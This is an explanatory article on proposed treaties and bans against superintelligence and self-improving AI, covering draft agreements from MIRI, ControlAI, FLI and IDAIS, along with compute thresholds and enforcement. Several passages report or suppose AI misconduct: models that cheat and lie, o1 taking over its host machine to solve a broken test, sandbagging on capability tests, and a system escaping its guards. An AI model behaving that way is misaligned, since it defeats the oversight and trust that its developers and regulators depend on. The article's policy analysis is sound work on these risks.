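# Treaties and Bans Proposed Against Superintelligence and Self-Improving AI

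## What the proposals would ban, and why their authors want a treaty

Since 2023, advocacy groups and researchers have published draft treaties, policy plans and open letters urging governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of these proposals would also ban AI that carries out the research behind its own successors. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and no state has signed a treaty against one. But in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress, Common Dreams reported.

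### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Because the definition covers all cognitive tasks, a chess engine doesn't qualify, and neither does a model that proves theorems but can't run a business. Below ASI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first, and they want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might quickly lead to ASI. A statute needs a more testable definition than "smarter", and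 the proposals differ on what it should be.

The automation of AI research is called recursive self-improvement. Broadly, the term covers any loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for the end point, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anyone drafting a ban has to choose between these definitions. The broader loop has already started, at least at Anthropic, but no AI system can yet design and develop its successor without human help.

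Building a new model takes engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). If the current model takes over part of this work, the same staff with the same machines can try more ideas each month. Some of those ideas work, so the next model is better, or arrives sooner, or both. That model can then do work its predecessor couldn't, and the loop repeats.

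Anthropic describes a small-scale version of AI self-improvement. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

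Such a loop would not necessarily keep accelerating. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez asks readers to suppose that two years' worth of progress takes twelve months, the next two years' worth takes six, then three, then six weeks. However long that series continued, the total time would never exceed twenty-four months. But this assumes that each step keeps taking half as long as the last. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their usual speed, progress would become ten times faster and then stay at that rate. Anthropic names several possible bottlenecks, including human review of code, judgement about which problems matter, chip fabrication and electricity. The company thinks a stall is unlikely but concedes that its curves may flatten.

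Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). No part of the work was fully autonomous by August. Claude models did the rating. The best outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also relies on company data. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR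 credited AI with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*). The 1.9 estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The claim that AI speeds up the work looks fairly well supported, but the size of the effect is much less certain, and the public depends on the developers for nearly all the data.

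### Computation, FLOP and chips

Nobody can measure a machine's intelligence before it exists, so several of the drafters base their bans on computation instead. An AI model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's output improves. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on two trillion tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

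An ordinary computer is far too slow for this, so training runs use AI chips, which perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100 is the standard unit of comparison, and regulators add up chips of different kinds in "H100-equivalents". An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real run. At that rate, one chip would need about 80 years for 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand chips would need a month. A run a hundred times larger would need a hundred thousand chips to finish in a month, plus the buildings, power and cooling for them.

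A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer must report a run, seek approval or stop. Such thresholds are attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities may show up only afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could enforce these limits because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and few firms make them. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would prohibit training it again. They set the limits low because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computation.

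### Why one country or company can't do it alone

Advocates of a treaty think a single company or country would achieve little by stopping work on superintelligence, because others would soon overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a halt but also describes short leads. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

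Stopping alone also removes little of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes control and kills everyone. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If one developer quits, the risk falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. That developer has given up its business and still faces most of the original danger. If its engineers and customers move to a rival, even this small reduction may disappear.

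A developer can sincerely want everyone to stop and still carry on. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Under a treaty, each party would give up its own attempt in return for everyone else's restraint. This is worthwhile only if the parties can check on one another, which is why verification takes up so much of MIRI's draft and why its authors insist that the United States and China both join.

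The argument hangs together, but it needs at least three premises, and there are serious people who reject each of them.

The case for a treaty depends on the danger being real. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI system's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and that nobody can read in the weights why a model did something or how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. MIRI's team argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, though it doesn't claim to have fully shown that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) will come too late. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if someone builds AI that outperforms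 humans at everything. Most respondents put it lower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that careful developers can make the risks very small, and calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming at all and says the danger lies in the people who control the software.

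The case for prohibition also assumes that nobody will see the danger in time. If clear warnings came early, governments could rely on a conditional halt, a duty to stop training that takes effect only once someone finds a specified danger. A prohibition binds from the start and ends only when stated conditions hold, if it ends at all. The case for it relies on the feedback loop, which Scher and colleagues think could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years of AI taking over AI research.

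Anthropic's record gives some support to each side. The company had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and said in August 2026 that it hadn't reached it. METR then calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data, and according to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since conceded in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold. Outsiders with enough access did detect the change, but they published about thirteen months after the acceleration began. Amodei wants to shorten that delay with evaluators inside the companies and legal speed limits on self-improvement. An advocate of prohibition would reply that thirteen months may be longer than the total time available to act.

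Others also have to be ready to copy, and the short lead times suggest that they are. So does Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reason for the redactions in METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". People dispute whether rivals would continue if the leaders offered to stop. Common Dreams reported that Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told critics of a pause that China also worries about existential risk. Amodei shares the fear of being overtaken but reaches the opposite conclusion, that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

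The advocates' argument depends on a specific form of this last premise, that rivals will race when nothing binds them but comply when they are monitored. National law would be enough if nobody would copy the banned work, and a treaty would not help if rivals would keep racing in secret after signing it.

### Treaties, roadmaps and statements

The proposals come as three kinds of document, and a fair criticism of one kind may not apply to another. One kind, the draft treaty, sets out obligations that states could agree to and the bodies that would enforce them. MIRI's draft is the fullest, with a complete text and commentary. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024, is closer to an outline.

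A policy roadmap lays out what governments should do, at home and internationally, and mostly leaves the legal wording to others. Examples include *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay also loosely fits this category. In it, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, demanded an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs.

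A signed statement makes one demand and relies on the number and standing of the people who sign it. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has organised two, the 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which is a single sentence of thirty words. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the later statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. He was right, though the statement was too short to include them. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the details. The Center for AI Safety described the exchange in its newsletter.

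| Date | Proposal and author | Type | What triggers the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, Future of Life Institute | Signed statement | Nothing further: an immediate pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | Essay in TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Essay, closest to a roadmap | Nothing further: an indefinite stop to large training runs |
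| October 2024 | *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI | Policy roadmap | Nothing further: a prohibition that covers AI that improves AI |
| November 2024 | Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Existential Risk Observatory | Draft treaty, in outline | A finding that loss of control is near |
| March 2025 | *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre | Policy roadmap | A system that exceeds set limits on computation and autonomy |
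| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute (text in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety) | Signed statement | Nothing further: a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| November 2025 | MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty | A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or research that advances towards ASI or undermines verification |

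## The first calls and drafts, 2023 to early 2024

The earliest of these texts asked companies to stop voluntarily. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months.

### A six-month pause

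The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange one quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". GPT-4 could stay on sale, and developers could keep working to make existing models more accurate or easier to interpret. The letter also quoted OpenAI's view that the leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computation, and added, "That point is now".

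Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits. Both men signed, as did Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind, The Decoder reported. Business Insider gave an early count of 1,125 signatures, and by August 2026 the total had reached 31,810. The text had leaked onto social media before its release, and people maliciously added false names before the institute was ready to check them.

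Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, but it didn't propose a figure. It also acknowledged that the reforms it wanted, such as new regulators and the tracking of large computing facilities, would take longer than six months. To people who feared that foreign rivals would catch up during the pause, it replied that six months was too short for that. This reply became less convincing by 2025, when Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. A pause that included every key actor would avoid the problem, but the institute could not make them all join.

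In the week of the letter, a policy centre asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. But the leading labs kept training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium.

One early objection was that a pause would hurt the safety research it was supposed to help. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research can hardly flourish while capabilities stand still, because the two are almost inseparable. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they did theory, philosophy and the occasional toy experiment. In effect, the field had already been through something like a pause, and it didn't get much done. This seems a weak objection to the letter, which would have left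 researchers six months with GPT-4, a much richer subject than anything they had before 2020. It has more force against a halt that lasts for decades.

### Yudkowsky's worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a halt of that length in TIME on 29 March 2023. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called the six-month moratorium better than none, but he hadn't signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its abilities at the time, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He argued that a failed first attempt would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

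Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (AI chips), track every GPU sold, and cap training computation, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. He considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it could talk or plan. He would drop this exception if it complicated matters.

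Most people remember the enforcement clause. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations", and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He did not call for nuclear strikes, but he wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs, and he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war. He later explained on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if the target threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

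Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether this was ordinary treaty enforcement. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and neither strike led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the precedents were of little use for a data centre in China or Russia. A third thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 per cent. This last argument is too simple, because the answer depends on how much the threat of a strike would lower the risk from AI and how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war, and nobody knows either figure.

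### A treaty with a cap on computation

Yudkowsky had called for multinational agreements without drafting one. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in November 2023, and Wasil posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, lists the treaty as *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, alongside several other early proposals.

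The draft has fourteen articles and borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its preamble describes the risks from AI as comparable to those of nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics. It also states that nobody should create human-level AI or superintelligence until the international community is confident it can control them, so the ban is meant to be temporary.

Each state's main duty would be to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Anyone who develops or uses a system between that threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits.

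That lower threshold of 10²¹ operations is very low. A single H100 chip running at a realistic speed performs that many in about a month, so a university group with one such chip could fall under the treaty, along with everyone who used its model. The cap, by contrast, covers too little. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so on a literal reading the treaty would miss most of the computation it is supposed to limit. A later draft could easily fix both problems.

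A separate clause prohibits human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, however little computation they take. The clause would apply if better algorithms one day produced such a system below the cap, but the draft contains no test for recognising one. It defines general intelligence as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and lawyers could dispute whether a particular chatbot qualifies. No clause covers recursive self-improvement. The first article defines "algorithmic improvement", but the draft never uses the term again. A lab could therefore use AI to develop better training methods, as long as the resulting models stayed under the cap and below human level.

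States would also have to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, though the draft doesn't say how many chips count as large. They would write and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a training run at the threshold or cutting off access to a dangerous model. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, protect whistleblowers and set up a hotline between leaders. An annual conference in Geneva would review the thresholds. The agency meant to verify all this doesn't exist yet, and the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it.

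The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Two countries such as Norway and New Zealand could therefore bring it into force without binding the United States or China. A party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A rival's secret AI project would presumably count, so the treaty would be easiest to leave when the other parties most needed it.

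### One laboratory for the world

Besides verification, the future agency would research how to control very powerful AI. Miotti had helped design a body for that purpose a month earlier. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with the sole right to train advanced AI models. Member states would forbid training above a set amount of computation outside the laboratory. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

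The consortium would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. It would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as ones for medicine, and all members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped this would attract countries that otherwise have no say in how AI develops.

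The monopoly is meant to end the race. A safer design usually costs more or does less (the paper calls this a "safety tax"), so in a competitive market the developer who chooses a less safe design wins. With no competitors, the consortium could accept the drawbacks of a safer one. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) combines the monopoly with the global cap, which stops everyone else and so lets the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race. This arrangement also partly answers the complaint that a halt would deprive alignment researchers of large models to study, since some would still have access to them.

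But the consortium would still be building AGI, and if nobody knows how to make one safe, its international staff doesn't either. An AGI that escaped from the consortium would be just as deadly as one that escaped from a company. Hausenloy and colleagues propose isolated networks, background checks, separate compartments for different teams and prison for people who leak. These are sensible precautions against spies, but they would do less against a system that outthinks its guards, so the plan's safety depends nearly entirely on the rule that work stops when a system isn't proven safe. The paper doesn't settle who would apply that rule, or what would keep the consortium's strongest members from using the only advanced AI in the world for themselves.

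The paper acknowledges other drawbacks. Several competing labs would probably make faster progress on safety than one. A method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model would be dangerous if it leaked, because outsiders could apply it to the largest existing models. Admitting more countries would make the moratorium more effective but the secrets harder to keep. As a compromise, the paper would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, which would sacrifice some security.

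Miotti and Wasil's treaty contains no exemption for such a laboratory. States would have to prohibit all work above the cap. The agency is supposed to find out how to control very powerful systems, but it is unclear whether it could train one.

### The Beijing red lines

These proposals mainly targeted the size of training runs. In March 2024, a statement targeting self-improvement itself came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, part of a series between Chinese and Western scientists. It had 24 signatories, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, including the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and people from the Chinese AI developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance.

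IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Under the first, no AI may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so building a successor counts as self-improvement. The other four concern systems that unduly increase their own power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of this.

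The words "able to" make the first line stricter than it may look, because a system that could improve itself unaided would cross it even if it never did. But the words "approval and assistance" permit a lab to have AI do most of its research, as long as humans approve each step and help. Anthropic's arrangement in 2026, in which Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision, would apparently be allowed. So the Beijing line forbids the end point of recursive self-improvement but not the broader loop. The statement doesn't define how much assistance is enough, and a human who clicks "approve" without understanding the change might satisfy the wording.

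For enforcement, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), senior Chinese officials met the group on the second day and "expressed enthusiasm". But the statement isn't binding, and Concordia AI noted that signatures from people at Zhipu and ByteDance didn't commit the companies to anything.

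The dialogues continued in Venice in September 2024, where participants proposed emergency agreements between national safety authorities, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes. The London declaration of 2026 is mostly about cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentions loss of control as a later challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

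### Thresholds, inspections and an end to the ban

These texts left three large gaps for anyone who wanted to turn them into law. Hausenloy and colleagues, like Miotti and Wasil, chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the only reason the consortium paper gives is that frontier models were then using about that much computation. That shows a regulator how much computation the industry used in 2023, but not how much is dangerous. Both groups expected algorithmic progress to make the limit too generous and wanted to revise it, but neither supplied a rule for how far or how fast it should fall.

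Verification was even less developed in these proposals. Hausenloy and colleagues thought that member states would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. This might work for a start-up that rents its chips, but it wouldn't catch a government or a company that trains in its own data centres. The draft treaty leaves inspections by independent evaluators, probably the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate, to a later protocol.

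Another question is when a ban should end. The draft treaty would let the agency lift the cap on "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The Beijing scientists would have developers use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems won't cross the red lines. A test shows that a system behaved well in the situations tried, while a proof would cover all the situations its assumptions allow, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model. Depending on which standard the parties chose, the same ban could last a few years or forever. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, which returned to these questions in *A Narrow Path*.

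## A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan to forbid AI that improves AI

Miotti's group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan assumes that AI could cause human extinction and sets out how to prevent this for at least twenty years without one country imposing its solution on the others. ControlAI's staff wrote it because they had found no other plan that tried to cover the whole problem.

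### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the controls don't collapse when states compete or a rogue developer ignores them. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, then use this to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

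In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Miotti called the twenty-year figure a "forcing function" because drafters have to ask whether their measures would together stop superintelligence for that long, and can't settle for measures that each help a little. He also thought governments need roughly twenty years to build institutions and a new science, while superintelligence might be only three to fifteen years away. The twenty years are a minimum, so the ban wouldn't simply expire when they ended. Meanwhile, Miotti expected other kinds of AI to transform work and education within a decade.

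Phase 0 would require that AI systems not improve other AIs, not be able to break out of their environment, not be "unbounded", and stay below a limit on general intelligence.

### No AIs improving AIs

Miotti considers the first condition necessary because self-improvement would undo every other limit. A cap on training computation, for example, achieves little if AI systems keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. He also argues that people couldn't follow what was happening once AI systems were improving one another at machine speed.

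The plan forbids AI from playing "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". The ban covers only "found systems", ControlAI's name for software produced by mathematical optimisation, such as ChatGPT, whose weights come from training. It does not cover software whose instructions people wrote, such as a spreadsheet program.

A Narrow Path lets a programmer at an AI company use a coding assistant to correct typos and write "trivial functions". The clear case Miotti wants to prevent is GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5. Most programming with an assistant falls between the two. A programmer might ask for a function, change a few lines and save perhaps an hour. Any one of these functions may be trivial, but a thousand of them could make up most of a training system, so a regulator would have to decide whether to judge them separately or together.

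A model that writes most of its successor's training code would clearly break the rule. But the amount of code is a poor guide to its importance. A function that tries a range of learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights) and keeps the best one may be twenty lines long, and many programmers would call it trivial, but it directly improves the model.

Models can also write a new model's training data or grade its answers during training. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later brief for legislators, states that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", which seems to cover both. It would be hard to call a model's role minor if it produced most of the training data. Accidental influence is the difficult case, because companies train on text from the internet, some of which chatbots wrote. Older models therefore shape newer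 ones without anybody intending it, and a workable law would need a rule about intent or quantity.

Automated search over neural network layouts, or architectures, would presumably be legal if a handwritten program tries a thousand layouts and keeps the best. Ordinary training is also a handwritten program that improves a found system, so a rule against that would ban training altogether. But if a trained model proposes the layouts, one found system is improving another, and the ban applies as soon as the model's role is major. The two programs might do the same job equally fast. Treating them differently makes sense if the worry is that nobody understands the trained model, but much less sense if the worry is speed.

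Miotti said the rule would not cover an AI that transcribes a meeting at an AI company, or NVIDIA's use of AI to design chips. The first exception is harmless, but the second leaves a slower version of the feedback loop in place, because better chips allow more training for the same money.

It is also unclear how a regulator would detect violations. Miotti wants companies to adopt protocols against recursive self-improvement and teach their employees that it is dangerous, and he would leave borderline cases to the courts. Inspectors could demand records of which code a model wrote, but an engineer can ask a model for an idea and write the code by hand. Under ControlAI's brief, a regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and seek criminal charges against it. Engineers facing these penalties would need a much clearer boundary than the words "major" and "trivial" provide.

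### What the ban would interrupt

The self-improvement rule drew criticism as soon as ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong. One commenter wanted to drop it, keep the other three conditions, and rely more on rules that respond to dangers as they appear. He thought the rule would be too unpopular to implement or, if governments softened it, too weak to be useful. He also thought it would add little protection. The rule is meant to prevent an accidental explosion in capabilities and to stop hostile groups from using AI to build forbidden models faster. He considered the likelihood of such an explosion controversial and thought other measures would work better against hostile groups.

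ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems greatly reduced the burden, since the rule would apply to a very small subset of AI activities and would not affect most harmless software. Another reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

That reader is right about the definition, but the reply has some merit. The rule wouldn't stop a hospital or a law firm from using ChatGPT, because neither is using it to build AI. The burden would fall almost entirely on AI developers, and the exemption for handwritten software would help them little, since their coding assistants are all found systems. They would have strong reasons to oppose the rule and, if it were adopted, to interpret the word "trivial" broadly.

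In 2024, Miotti could say only that Anthropic and OpenAI reported using their models to speed up their engineers. By Anthropic's count, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. The phrase "a major role" in ControlAI's rule is hard to read as permitting this. Unlike the Beijing red line, the rule has no exception for work that humans approve and assist.

Enforcing the rule today would therefore mean taking Claude off those projects and returning the work to people. It would also stop some safety research, like Anthropic's experiment on weaker models supervising stronger ones. The experiment aimed to make AI easier to control, but the Claude agents in it were doing research on how to train AI. Anyone who expects automated research to solve alignment would see this as a major loss. ControlAI would presumably answer that people can't rely on safety work by systems they don't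 understand.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9 times its old rate, removing AI would reduce the pace to about 1.2 times that rate. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because staff would reorganise their work and METR's figures are uncertain. Still, a strictly enforced rule would be strong enough to matter. The commenter's other worry, that companies and governments would never accept a strict version, is harder to answer now than it was in 2024.

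### Escape, predictability and general intelligence

The condition on breaking out is meant to stop an AI system from evading its safeguards by leaving the environment where they apply. ControlAI's British brief states that AI systems must not escape their designated environments. They also must not access outside systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope of access unsafe, so a company's permission would not make such access legal.

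Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, reported in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a computer-security puzzle that was too broken to solve as intended. The model gained control of the machine hosting the puzzle, started a new copy of the puzzle and solved it there. It never left the server, and people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases. Developers would have to show that a model lacks the ability to escape, or else remove or contain that ability. Miotti says the model "shouldn't be around" if they can't.

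An "unbounded" AI is one whose abilities its developer can't predict. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, but AI companies keep discovering new abilities in their models long after training. The condition would close off the path where a company builds something far more capable than it expected. To comply, a developer would need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system won't show certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. (The American version of ControlAI's brief accidentally reverses this, banning systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made".)

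For narrow systems this is fairly easy. A network trained only on cancer scans won't start hacking computers, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, stays within its field. Miotti thinks developers could also limit what a general model can do, for instance by proving that it had seen no chemistry in training and hadn't worked any out from its other data. The second part would be very hard to prove. Since the British brief covers development as well as deployment, a strict regulator could use this condition to block most new general-purpose models, whether or not they helped to build other AIs.

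The last condition bans AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks". Like the earlier drafts, the plan uses training computation as a proxy for intelligence. Miotti admits that this proxy does not account for better algorithms or for models such as o1, which improve their answers by computing for longer after training. He therefore proposes giving AI systems the same jobs as human remote workers. A system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, regardless of how much computation its training used.

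Miotti chose human performance because humans can do AI research, so a system that matches them in all areas could start improving AI itself. The test is more concrete than "smarter than humans", but it needs an agreed set of jobs and a passing score, and he expects the first attempts to be imperfect. A model might also do badly on the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A reviewer credited Giftson's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (2025) with raising this problem. Giftson wrote the critique for a policy sprint at Apart Research and judged that the plan's rules on capabilities were technically unsound. He proposed a moratorium on general AI systems until tools for analysing them catch up.

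### Licences and limits on computation

ControlAI's later lobbying campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, applies the principles of the 2024 plan, according to ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*. The campaign's briefs for legislators, which came before the draft bills, propose three licences and give the numbers a regulator would use.

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. To get one, it would have to submit plans for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Data centres and cloud providers able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be automatically approved if the product didn't make the model significantly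 more capable.

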